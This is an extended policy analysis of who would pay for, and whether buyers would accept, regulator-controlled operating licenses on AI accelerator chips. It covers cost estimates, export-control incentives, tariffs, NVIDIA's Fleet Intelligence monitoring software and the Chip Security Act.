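Commercial interest could pay for much of the engineering behind a governance license, because vendors already build similar security for their own reasons. It is less likely to make up for the profit vendors would lose on sales the license prevents, and that loss could easily be larger than the engineering cost.

### What the money has to buy

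| What someone must pay for | Why a vendor wants it anyway | What only governance needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security module, which checks firmware at startup | To keep altered firmware off the chip | The ability to halt a chip without a valid license |
| Chip identity, and storage the owner can't rewrite | To tie a paid key to one chip | Space to record every license used |
| Key management | To guard the key that signs firmware | A separate signing key for one or more regulators |
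| License delivery | To send keys to customers who buy them | Renewals for every chip, for as long as it runs |
| Hardening against tampering | To protect customers' data from thieves | Resistance to the chip's own owner |
| Outside testing | To find flaws before criminals do | Evidence that satisfies a regulator |

Vendors have already paid for part of this list. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that NVIDIA's data-center chips check their firmware and block a return to older versions. Since the H100, they have also had a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that keeps data confidential while the chip works on it. But these features would probably not stop an attacker with physical access to the chip.

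Closing that gap is expensive, and most customers have little reason to pay for it. A company that buys confidential computing wants it to work and won't attack its own chips. With a governance license, the most likely attacker is the chip's owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory.

Testing is also a continuing expense, because someone has to test every firmware release before it goes out. Petrie points out that if the vendor signs even one flawed release, owners who have not updated past it can exploit the flaw indefinitely.

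In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms could make the hardware secure enough in 18 months to four years. Newer estimates mostly concern location checks, which are simpler. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* put the cost of a software version at under $1 million for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's CSET, is less optimistic and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Tamper-proof hardware is harder to build. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports location checks, says that building them into the chip would probably take significantly more research.

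### A budget per chip

CNAS estimated how long the work would take but not what it would cost. As an illustration, 500 engineers who each cost $400,000 a year would cost $300 million over 18 months and $800 million over four years. If the fixed cost were $500 million and the vendor sold 5 million chips, it would come to $100 per chip. Another $50 per chip for extra parts and testing would bring the total to $150, or 0.5 percent of a $30,000 price.

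Now suppose that licensing also costs the vendor 1 percent of its sales, and that it would have earned $20,000 on each. Averaged over all its chips, that is $200 per chip, which is more than the engineering. In general, lost sales cost more if

ℓ × m > F/N + v,

where ℓ is the share of sales lost, m is the margin on a chip, F is the fixed cost, N is the number of chips, and v is the extra cost of each one. In this example, the two costs are equal when the vendor loses 0.75 percent of its sales.

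| What changes in the example | Engineering, per chip | Lost profit, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $150 | $200 |
| The vendor sells only 1 million chips | $550 | $200 |
| A tamper-resistant enclosure adds $100 | $250 | $200 |
| Only 0.5 percent of sales are lost | $150 | $100 |
| Another buyer takes every refused chip | $150 | $0 |
| 4.5 percent of sales are lost | $150 | $900 |

The last two rows matter most. During a shortage, a vendor can sell a refused chip to the next customer in the queue, so engineering is the only cost. Once supply is plentiful, the loss could be well above 1 percent. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 225,000 a year, or 4.5 percent of the 5 million chips in the example. Better engineering can't reduce this loss, because the license is meant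 to stop these sales.

Some lawful buyers would also buy elsewhere, though nobody knows how many. An expert told Marketplace (2025) that many potential purchasers would be uncomfortable with chips that report their location, and a license that can halt the chip is more intrusive.

NVIDIA could easily afford the engineering. It reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter to October 2026, so it earns $500 million in about 14 hours. A start-up that sells 50,000 chips would have to recover $10,000 on each to cover the same $500 million.

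The budget also omits the regulator's staff. Signing files costs almost nothing, but somebody has to decide who should get them, and no vendor needs that work done for commercial reasons. If staff time cost $25,000 a year for each of 2,000 owners, the regulator would spend $50 million a year, or $10 for each of the 5 million chips.

### Customers who might pay

A vendor that sells keys to locked features already needs chip identities, key management and a delivery service. Suppose one buyer in ten pays $2,000 to unlock something. On 5 million chips that brings in $1 billion, more than the $750 million that licensing would cost in the example. (This counts as new money only if the vendor couldn't have charged for the feature in the price of the chip.)

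Customers who want the feature would pay for the licensing system, but the vendor would spend only enough on security to protect that revenue. If 5 percent of those customers found a way around the lock, the vendor would lose $50 million. Adding $100 of tamper resistance to every chip would cost $500 million, so the vendor would accept the loss. The vendor's incentive to maintain the lock ends when competition or a shortage leads it to turn the feature on for everyone. It could then close its key service, as Intel may have done with On Demand, but a regulator would need license renewals to continue for years.

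Commercial and governance interests are most closely aligned in what CNAS calls robust product differentiation. A tamper-resistant limit on linking gaming cards might both protect accelerator sales and persuade the government to leave those cards out of its export controls.

Customers with something to protect might pay for stronger security. Longview Philanthropy notes that AI developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, yet a thief could copy them as ordinary files. It also says that AI laboratories are increasingly interested in hardware security and are hiring for it. Suppose a laboratory keeps a $500 million model on 50,000 chips, and better hardware cuts the chance of theft from 3 percent to 1 percent. That reduction is worth $10 million, or $200 per chip, which would cover the $150. Customers who worry about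 chip theft might pay more.

This money would pay for real hardening against tampering, because a laboratory has to guard against insiders with physical access to its machines, but it would not pay for a regulator's power to stop those machines. CNAS's contrast between Apple's Secure Enclave and the Clipper chip shows what buyers accept. The Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones, runs only approved software and deters theft. The Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s, had a back door that let officials read private data. A laboratory would pay for a device like the Secure Enclave and might pay to avoid one like the Clipper chip.

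A vendor could also make security a premium feature, selling hardened chips to laboratories at a higher price and leaving the standard chip unchanged. Smugglers would then buy the standard chip. But because a second design is expensive, the vendor might instead build the security module into every die and turn it on only for customers who pay. A regulator could then have this dormant capacity switched on in every chip for little extra cost. Laboratories would pay only for enough security to protect their model weights, whether or not the chip could also enforce a license.

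### Safeguards in exchange for markets

Export controls cost chipmakers far more than $750 million, so a government could offer them customers instead of cash. Governments have encouraged new vaccines with advance market commitments, which are binding contracts that guarantee a market for a product a firm has yet to develop. CNAS proposed a version for exports, in which the Commerce Department would promise chipmakers future access to foreign markets if they installed specified security features. For example, it could promise not to extend controls to more countries, or to end its presumption that exports to lower-risk customers in China will be refused. Petrie likewise expects chipmakers to have a reason to adopt licensing if it lets them sell to customers they would otherwise lose.

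At a margin of $20,000 per chip, a vendor would need to sell about 37,500 additional chips to cover the $750 million engineering cost. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes how export rules could allow extra sales in return for better security. A January 2025 rule let a company in a partly restricted country receive up to 1,700 H100-equivalent chips a year without an export license. Burga proposed cutting that to 200 in places with a high risk of smuggling, unless the chips had a security certificate. A vendor with the certificate could then sell another 1,500 chips a year to each customer that wanted the full amount, for a profit of $30 million per customer. At that rate, 25 such customers would cover the engineering cost in one year. Washington has since abandoned the rule, but it could attach the same condition to another one.

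Encryption is a precedent. In 2016 the government exempted sensitive data from its usual export restrictions if the owner encrypted it to a high standard. According to Burga, every major American cloud company now offers a service that meets the standard.

When market access is the incentive, the vendor pays for the security upfront and recovers the money from its new customers. The government decides how much security to require, and can require more for riskier destinations. Burga would make chipmakers prove that their safeguards work, since BIS lacks the staff to test them all. This saves public money, but it lets the vendor choose who tests its safeguards, and the vendor has no reason to exceed the minimum standard. The independent review that Petrie recommends would help with this.

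CNAS and Petrie include some sales to China in the exchange, while Burga would exclude China and Russia because a determined state might defeat any safeguard. Excluding China would mean giving up a market that Jensen Huang told Congress in December 2026 was worth about $100 billion a year. Sales to China would pay the most for safeguards, but China is also the most able to break them, so a weaker lock might be good enough only in less lucrative markets.

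Chipmakers would also have to believe the promise, and a contract would be more convincing than a policy statement. A vendor that expected $2 billion in profit from a new market would spend $750 million on safeguards only if it saw at least a 37.5 percent chance that the market would still be open when the chips were ready. NVIDIA designed the H20 to fit one set of rules and wrote off $4.5 billion when they changed, so it might doubt a promise that had to last four years.

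This incentive disappears if the government opens the market without requiring safeguards, or if the other country stops buying. The Institute for Security and Technology found no sign that allowing sales had changed China's effort to develop its own chips. A shortage also suspends the incentive, because a vendor that can't supply its existing customers gains little from new ones. But the hardware would take years to develop, so a vendor that started now might finish at about the time it needed more customers.

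### Public money and philanthropy

Governments and foundations can pay for work that has no commercial return. The later CNAS paper suggests several American funders, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. It also proposes that the government pay people who find flaws in the chips' security, but neither proposal describes an existing budget.

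Longview Philanthropy offered $2 million to $10 million for research on the subject, including prototypes of offline licensing that work on current NVIDIA chips. It also considered giving another $2 million to $10 million to start an organization that would build a more flexible system and aim to have it working within two to three years. At most, the two amounts would total $20 million, or 4 percent of the illustrative fixed cost.

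Grants of this size can't put a security module on millions of chips, but they can fund tests of whether one would work. They are especially useful for outside testing, because a foundation has no reason to hide a flaw that would embarrass a chipmaker. Longview wanted to fund attacks on the parts that all such systems depend on, like the memory that stores secret keys, and to find flaws that a vendor could fix only in its next generation of chips. But the firmware will need testing for as long as the vendor keeps changing it, and the grant will eventually run out.

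### When the government takes a share

The United States has already traded access to China for money rather than safeguards. In August 2025, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licenses (Lowenkron and Sasso, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, 2025). President Trump explained that NVIDIA should pay the country something in return for "a release" from the restrictions (OPB, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%*, 2025).

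The first arrangement raised little money. Later that month, NVIDIA's chief financial officer said no regulation yet required the payment (Fortune, 2025). NVIDIA then sold only about $50 million of H20s in a quarter, and 15 percent of that would have been about $7.5 million.

The government sought a larger share of H200 sales. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports Huang's testimony that Trump asked for half, Huang offered 15 percent, and Trump settled on 25. Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the first deal had raised legal doubts, the government turned the share into an import tariff in January 2026, as HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* explains. Chips made in Taiwan for Chinese customers must first go to the United States for testing, where the importer pays the duty, before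 going on to China. Chips that stay in American data centers are exempt. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) calls the tariff largely a condition for letting NVIDIA sell to China.

By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved almost 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies, but NVIDIA had shipped far fewer. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them. If the duty applied to the full sale price, it raised $600 million that quarter, enough to cover the fixed cost in the illustrative budget.

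There is no sign that the money went to oversight. Customs duties normally go into the government's general funds, and news reports of the deal mention no share for BIS. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. The H200 licenses do come with conditions. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) mentions an inspection in the United States, and Dataconomy adds a ban on military use and a cap on sales to China at half the US volume. An inspection before export can confirm what NVIDIA is shipping, but not who later uses the chips.

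The deal also shows how much a chipmaker will pay for access to a market. The 25 percent duty on a $30,000 chip is $7,500. If the entire $500 million fixed cost of licensing were spread over the 580,000 approved chips, licensing would cost about $910 per chip, including $50 for each chip on top of the fixed cost. NVIDIA agreed to pay roughly eight times that in duty. A government that had asked for a security module instead could probably have got one, though not in time for chips that already existed.

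Taking a share of sales gives the government a financial reason to approve them. Suppose a vendor would earn $20,000 on a chip without the duty, but with it the vendor earns $12,500 and the government collects $7,500. Refusing the sale would then cost the government $7,500 in revenue, and would cost the vendor less than it would have without the duty. At that rate, refusing all 580,000 chips would have cost the government about $4.4 billion. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, objected to the first deal on these grounds, saying "We shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue."

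So far, the money doesn't seem to have determined policy. In November, Washington tightened its controls on Chinese access to foreign data centers, which cost American companies potential sales. And $600 million is only about 0.01 percent of a year's federal revenue. The larger conflict of interest would arise if the government bought part of NVIDIA, a proposal Trump has discussed publicly. The government would then profit from NVIDIA's sales everywhere and lose money if a lock on the chips drove buyers away.

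A fee could fund oversight without rewarding approval if BIS charged it for each application, kept the money, and collected the same amount whether it approved or refused. Ten dollars per chip would cover the $50 million of staff time in the earlier example.

### Why nobody wants to go first

Even a vendor that would benefit if every chip had a lock may not want to be the first to add one. Suppose two vendors sell similar chips, and adding the lock costs $150 per chip. A vendor that adds it alone loses another $600 per chip in profit as customers move to its rival, which gains $600. If both add it, customers can't switch to a chip without the lock, so each vendor loses only $100 per chip in sales. The government also relaxes its export controls if both vendors add the lock, but not if only one does, and this is worth $400 per chip to each vendor.

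| Result for one vendor, per chip | Rival adds the lock | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the lock | +$150 | −$750 |
| Doesn't | +$600 | $0 |

Each vendor does better without the lock whatever its rival does, so neither adds it, although both would be $150 better off if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A common mandate solves it by requiring both vendors to add the lock, so neither loses customers to the other.

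Advance export market commitments could solve the same problem without compulsion if the government rewarded each vendor separately. In this example, if any vendor that added the lock gained access worth more than $850 per chip, adding it would be the better choice in every case. CNAS also argues that firms that start early will more easily show compliance when rules arrive.

In a shortage, going first costs much less. If the rival is sold out too, customers can't leave, and the vendor that adds a lock loses only the $150. This may help explain why NVIDIA was willing in November 2026 to require foreign neoclouds to run its location software. NVIDIA will also send inspectors to check sites in person, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). But NVIDIA controls this software and could make it optional again, whereas a security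 module designed into a die would still be there when the shortage ended.

Chipmakers appear to care whether a rule also covers their rivals. Huang said NVIDIA would comply with revenue sharing if the government adopted it through proper procedures and applied it to the whole industry, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

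Burga warns that a mandate could force chipmakers to install mechanisms that are not ready. Burga would mandate only well-understood ones, such as location checks. CSET suggests letting companies try different methods of location checking before BIS decides whether to require one. A mandate would also make companies fund only the mechanisms it required. The Chip Security Act, for example, would make exporters pay to detect diversion, but not to build operating licenses.

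The fixed cost would also burden small chipmakers most, which could reduce competition for NVIDIA. Sharing a design would lessen this disadvantage. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that includes most large chip and computing companies, already publishes Caliptra, an open specification for a chip's basic security hardware. If ten firms split the $500 million equally, a start-up selling 50,000 chips would need to recover $1,000 per chip instead of $10,000.

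Finally, an American mandate can't stop customers from buying foreign chips. CNAS thinks only a few allied countries would need to cooperate, because they control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. Their cooperation would keep vendors from losing customers to one another as long as chips made outside that supply chain, such as Huawei's, remained clearly worse.

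## Does commercial licensing make governance licensing easier to accept?

Even if someone pays for governance licensing, chip owners still have to accept it. Commercial licensing could help a little, because people object less to a locked product when they know such locks are common. But buyers abroad also worry that the American government could stop chips they have already paid for from working, and commercial licensing doesn't prepare them for that.

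The argument that commercial licenses prepare the way for governance licenses has three premises:

1. Buyers already accept hardware that needs a key.
2. Vendors have already built the parts that a governance license would use.
3. Buyers who accept a vendor's key would accept a regulator's.

If all three are true, governance licensing is a small change from what the industry does now. CNAS made part of this argument by comparing an operating license to the product keys that unlock software.

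### How buyers judge locked products

There is little sign that buyers like hardware that needs a license key. Intel On Demand seems to have ended without becoming popular, and Intel had faced similar complaints before. Around 2010 it sold a Pentium processor, the G6951, with some of its capability locked, and charged $50 for a code to unlock it. Critics thought it unfair to charge for things the processor could already do. *Consumer Response to Versioning* (Gershoff, Kivetz and Keinan, 2011) lists the processor among several products that angered customers, along with a Motorola phone on which the network operator Verizon had disabled most of the Bluetooth features. Verizon paid more than $10 million to settle a class action over the phone.

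The same paper reports experiments on whether people care how a firm makes its cheaper product, even when the product is the same. In one, based on IBM's slowed printer, 76 people chose between two printers from competing brands, each printing 15 pages a minute. Brand X also sold a faster model. Some participants read that Brand X made its faster printer by adding a chip to the slower one. Others read that it made its slower printer by adding a chip to the faster one, and the rest read nothing about how the printers were made.

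Participants then rated how unfair, unethical and unacceptable the process was on 7-point scales. The average rating was 4.7 among people who had read about slowing a printer down, 3.4 among those who had read about speeding one up, and 3.3 among those given no information. On a 13-point scale where 7 is neutral, people who had read about the slowing on average preferred the competitor's printer (9.2), while the other participants preferred Brand X's (5.1).

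A second experiment bears more directly on whether buyers get used to locks. In it, 135 members of an online panel imagined buying a phone whose maker also sold a better model. Some read that the two phones had the same software, and that the maker had added code to the cheaper one to disable Bluetooth, video and some storage. Others read that each phone had its own software. About half of the participants also read that the production method was very common, and that companies such as Apple and Sony used it.

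| | Unfairness (1 to 7) | Likelihood of buying (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Features disabled by added code | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| The same, described as common | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Separate software | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| The same, described as common | 3.4 | 3.8 |

When people didn't know the practice was common, disabling features raised perceived unfairness and lowered the likelihood of buying by 1.9 points each. When a couple of sentences in a magazine told them it was common, the differences shrank by about two-thirds, to 0.7 and 0.6. This is good evidence that people can get used to locks when they learn that other companies use them too, but it doesn't show that they would accept a lock that somebody else controlled for a different purpose.

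Two other experiments varied how closely the versions resembled each other. In one, 90 people read about a company that sold a 256 MB and a 512 MB music player. About half read that the company made the smaller player by removing and destroying a memory chip from the larger one. They rated this 5.8 for unfairness when both players were the same color and 4.9 when the colors differed. The rest read that the company made the larger player by adding a chip, and color made no significant difference to their ratings. In the other experiment, 84 students read that the company had disconnected the chip and either left it inside or destroyed it. The researchers found that making the versions less alike reduces the objection, even when the difference is hidden inside the case. This counts against license-gating, because the vendor has to leave the working circuitry in place.

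None of these four experiments offered people a key to restore what was missing. The participants were also ordinary consumers saying what they would do. A company that buys 10,000 accelerators has staff to compare costs, and it probably worries less about fairness than about depending on its supplier.

A governance license might even seem fairer than a commercial one. Gershoff and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted a higher price if it covered the seller's costs. Buyers might likewise accept a lock that prevents harm and earns the vendor nothing. If so, a history of commercial locks could make them less willing to accept a regulator's lock, because they would suspect it was another way to charge them.

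Foreign buyers could also find it unfair if American law required locks only on exported chips. According to the researchers, people judge an offer by comparing it with the most similar one they know of. The operator of a data center in Malaysia could compare its locked chip with an identical unlocked one in Texas.

### Which parts exist

NVIDIA already runs a free service that identifies individual chips and checks their firmware. It announced the service, later named Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and released it in May 2026. The customer installs a small program called an agent on each computer that holds the chips. The agent sends NVIDIA's cloud service readings of power use, temperature, errors and how busy each chip is, and the customer can see them on a dashboard.

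Every day, or whenever the customer asks, the service also checks that nobody has altered the chips. The agent requests measurements of firmware and settings from each chip, and the chip signs them with a certificate stored on the device. A server at NVIDIA compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. According to NVIDIA, this check works on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper chips. Those include the H200, which the US government has been licensing for export to China.

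Much of this would be useful for a governance license, which also depends on identifying individual chips and on unaltered firmware. But in Petrie's design, the chip itself is built not to work without a valid file, and Fleet Intelligence has no such function. NVIDIA says the software can't change how a chip is configured or how it operates. Tom's Hardware points out that NVIDIA could not use the software to switch off chips that turned up in China, though it could probably work out how they got there.

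The two systems also differ in what happens when an owner doesn't cooperate. If a smuggler never installs the agent, the chip works normally and reports nothing, but a chip that requires a license stops working if the smuggler never loads one.

Fleet Intelligence is also not widespread yet. It monitors a little over 100,000 chips, while Amazon alone has just agreed to install another two million. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

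Early customers had ordinary commercial reasons to use Fleet Intelligence. The cloud company Lambda, for example, praised its alerts for catching faults early. This fits the normalization argument's account of how acceptance begins. But in early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. On November 30, NVIDIA announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use Fleet Intelligence, but gave no start date. The software would now verify the identity and location of chips for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

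Buyers may well accept the software, but they would do so to get chips, not because they have become used to it. Richard Rudometkin, the sales executive with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would certainly adopt it if promising to do so helped get his customers approved. That incentive is strong during a shortage, but it would weaken once other suppliers had chips to spare.

### From a vendor's key to a regulator's

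NVIDIA has publicly rejected the idea that a regulator's key would be a small step. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) says that NVIDIA's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving. It also rejects the comparison between kill switches and the feature that lets people wipe a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses whether to use that feature.

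In the statement, NVIDIA had to convince Chinese buyers that no lock existed while asking American lawmakers not to require one. Chinese regulators had summoned the company's executives the week before to ask about possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, and NVIDIA published its reply in both English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer, who used to work on cybersecurity for the American government.

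Reber makes a good point about control. A customer could ignore Intel's offer of an On Demand key, but an operating license lets someone else stop the whole chip. Accepting an On Demand key doesn't commit a customer to accepting an operating license.

His point about hackers is weaker, at least against offline licensing. If chips obeyed remote shutdown commands, a thief who stole the signing key could shut down every chip. Under offline licensing, the thief could only keep chips running, because a chip stops only when it has no license. To stop chips, an attacker would have to block new licenses until the old ones ran out. Six-day licenses could run out if the regulator's signing system broke down for a week and owners had no spare licenses. NVIDIA is right to worry about a single point of failure, though longer licenses and spares would reduce the risk.

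The statement also objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, and calls them secret. A governance license doesn't have to be secret, because the law could require it openly and the vendor could list it in the chip's specification, as NVIDIA did when it labeled cards that had the mining limiter. Consent is harder to obtain, because a buyer who needs accelerators may have no good alternative.

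NVIDIA has since become more willing to track chips, but not to disable them. When it announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it described the software as optional and repeated that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Less than a year later, the software became compulsory for some customers. That change might make customers doubt any promise that a location check will never be used to switch chips off.

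Arguing for small steps has a general weakness. If each step makes the next one easier, people who oppose the last step have a reason to fight the first. For example, Chinese regulators questioned NVIDIA about tracking when it was only a proposal in Washington, and NVIDIA denied that its chips had it.

NVIDIA's statement also makes it harder for the company to sell the kind of license that is supposed to get buyers used to governance licensing. An accelerator that stopped when its owner missed a payment would be much like the car with the remote parking brake.

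### What Congress is asking for

Congress has so far kept location checks separate from off-switches. Foster's original plan, reported by Reuters in May 2025, would have covered both. The Chip Security Act, introduced that month, focused on location. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that avoided any suggestion of mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also left the question of slowing chips down for later study and excluded consumer hardware.

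The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill on March 26, 2026. The vote was 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who introduced the bill in the House. The bill would give the Commerce Department one year to require a way of verifying whether an exported chip has been illegally diverted. The department would also have a year to write a rule on reporting to BIS whenever a check found evidence of tampering or could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries.

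Rehman finds this version weaker than the one from May 2025. The earlier bill set both deadlines at 180 days and said that Commerce "shall" require any enhanced mechanism it judged appropriate, while the revised one says "may". Inspections would be periodic but would not have to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could move chips back before the inspectors arrived. Keeping a record of every exported chip's location and user would be optional.

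| | Fleet Intelligence | Chip Security Act, March 2026 version | Governance license |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | The owner installs software that reports on the chip | Commerce chooses among inspections, company statements and signals from the chip | The owner loads a signed file before the chip will run |
| If a chip is in the wrong place | NVIDIA may find out | Someone must report it to BIS | The regulator stops renewing its license |
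| Can it stop the chip? | No | It doesn't have to | Yes |

The chip industry opposed the bill anyway. On March 3, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA and AMD, said it could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned of damage to global trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). CCIA and other trade associations asked Congress to have experts from NIST and industry evaluate the technology before requiring it.

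The claim that location checks may be infeasible looks weak. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that NVIDIA had called software-based checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already ran on H100s. It also objected that the associations wanted proof at global scale before anyone deployed the technology that widely. Foster's account of his private talks with NVIDIA, which MIT Technology Review published on November 12, also suggests that the checks are feasible. And an exporter might not need a new on-chip mechanism, since the committee's version of the bill lists inspections as an option. The complaint about cost and foreign trust is harder to dismiss.

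Some companies supported the bill. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that the signatories of a letter backing it included GeoComply, which sells location checks and would presumably gain customers from it.

In July, lawmakers moved the act and two other export-control measures into the annual defense bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes this as a new escalation of the rivalry with China. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the White House to soften or remove the chip provisions. They had more at stake than location checks, because one of the other measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The last necessary approval came on December 3, and Faisal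 reported the next day that congressional leaders expected to release the final text soon.

Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, the day its chairman, Tim Scott, gave that approval. Scott asked whether companies like NVIDIA could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written testimony, Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but said he had come to recognize that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He promised to comply with whatever policy the government chose. He did not mention the Chip Security Act, and he neither repeated nor withdrew the company's objection to kill switches.

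The unanimous committee vote shows that location checks are politically acceptable in Washington. It is much weaker evidence of support for operating licenses, because the bill did not require any. Newsroom America reports that Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced chips, with each license verified before a chip could connect. That bill may be a better test of whether operating licenses are politically acceptable.

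### Buyers outside the United States

The most serious objection to a governance license is that foreign customers may turn to other suppliers if an American key controls their chips. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that even tracking would make buyers question whether American AI technology is reliable, and recommends giving BIS more money and staff to enforce existing controls instead. A lock that drove buyers away would also defeat an aim stated in a July 2025 draft of the act, that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide.

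How many buyers would switch to rival chips depends on how much better American chips are and how badly a license refusal would hurt. Suppose an American chip does $50,000 worth of work over its life, and a rival chip at the same price does $40,000 worth. If a regulator stopped the American chip halfway through its life, the buyer would lose $25,000 worth of work. The buyer should switch only if it thinks the chance of this is more than 40 percent. If a refusal would also disrupt the buyer's business, bringing the total loss to $100,000, any chance above 10 percent would be enough to justify switching.

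| Value of rival chip's work | Buyer switches above this chance, if a refusal costs $25,000 | Buyer switches above this chance, if a refusal costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 40% | 10% |
| $49,000 | 4% | 1% |

Buyers will tolerate considerable political risk for a chip that far outperforms the alternatives. But if a rival nearly catches up, even a small chance of being refused a license can lead them to buy from it instead. The lock would also help the rival catch up, because money from the rival's early sales would fund better designs.

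The loss from a refusal can be much larger than the price of the chip. NVIDIA's statement mentions its chips in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where a sudden stop could endanger lives. These examples overstate the problem because CNAS proposed locking only high-performance data-center chips. But a hospital that relied on an AI service in a locked data center could still be harmed if the chips stopped working.

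A government may also reject locked chips that its companies would have bought. China has already held its companies back from buying the H200, and it treated the possibility of tracking in the H20 as a security risk. Tracking doesn't explain all of China's reluctance, since Beijing also wants its own chip industry to grow. But a lock would give Beijing another argument against the chips, and other governments might find it convincing too.

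Foreign buyers already depend on the United States, because Washington can block their next shipment and an American vendor signs the firmware updates that keep their chips secure. But a buyer who loses access to new chips can still use the old ones for years, and a governance license would put those at risk too.

Another reply is that some buyers cannot get unlocked American chips because Washington would refuse the export. They can choose only between a locked American chip, a foreign chip and nothing. Locked chips could increase American sales in countries where export controls are strict, as CNAS hopes. In allied countries that can already buy freely, the lock would only make the product worse.

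Sharing the key among several regulators, as Petrie suggested, most directly addresses the fear of Washington. Suppose five governments, including the United States, hold keys and a license needs signatures from any three. The United States could not stop a chip in Malaysia unless two other governments also refused to sign. If all five had to sign, any one of them could stop the chip, and a foreign buyer would be worse off than with a single American key.

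Sharing control over licenses helps most when governments broadly agree about whom to refuse, for example a criminal group or the owner of a data center that breaks a treaty they have signed. It helps much less in a dispute between states. A foreign buyer most fears an American refusal that the buyer's own government opposes. An American regulator enforcing export controls would want the power to refuse in that case, so no rule about how many signatures a license needs can satisfy both.

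Shared keys would also have to cover the firmware. Otherwise, the US government could order an American vendor to issue an update that changes whose signatures its chips accept. Foreign governments would have more reason to trust the arrangement if the chip required several governments to sign any update that changed the rules, but this would slow down fixes for urgent flaws.

### When a safety rule protects the vendor

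Customers also have reason to worry about the opposite problem, that a vendor could use a safety rule as cover for locks that mainly make money. In the phone experiment, people objected less to disabled features when they read that the practice was common. A law that put a lock on every AI chip would make locks common, so governance licensing could make commercial licensing easier to accept, instead of the other way around.

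This could happen when chips are resold. Suppose owners resell 200,000 chips a year, and each new owner has to register with the vendor to keep receiving licenses. If registration costs the vendor $20 per chip and it charges $500, it profits by $96 million a year from a rule meant to stop smuggling. A vendor that wanted to sell more new chips could also stop supporting licenses for old ones, saying that their security was out of date. That would sometimes be true, and customers would find it hard to tell when it was.

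Rules against tampering could also protect commercial locks. If the same firmware checked the regulator's license and the vendor's, an owner who bypassed the vendor's lock just to use a feature they hadn't paid for might trigger a report to BIS, which would make them look like a smuggler. Antitrust law offers customers limited protection, since the old decrees on leasing bound only the companies they named, and a vendor could argue that the law required its lock.

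Compulsory monitoring can also give a vendor useful information. Fleet Intelligence reports how busy each chip is. NVIDIA now takes a share of the rental revenue from some smaller cloud companies, and this data would help it check what they owe or decide who gets the next shipment. There is no evidence that NVIDIA uses the data this way. NVIDIA says it collects fault data to predict failures, and it lets customers inspect the monitoring agent's code. But foreign neoclouds will no longer be able to decline monitoring, and in Southeast Asia, NVIDIA has reportedly tied monitoring to partner status, which is a commercial privilege.

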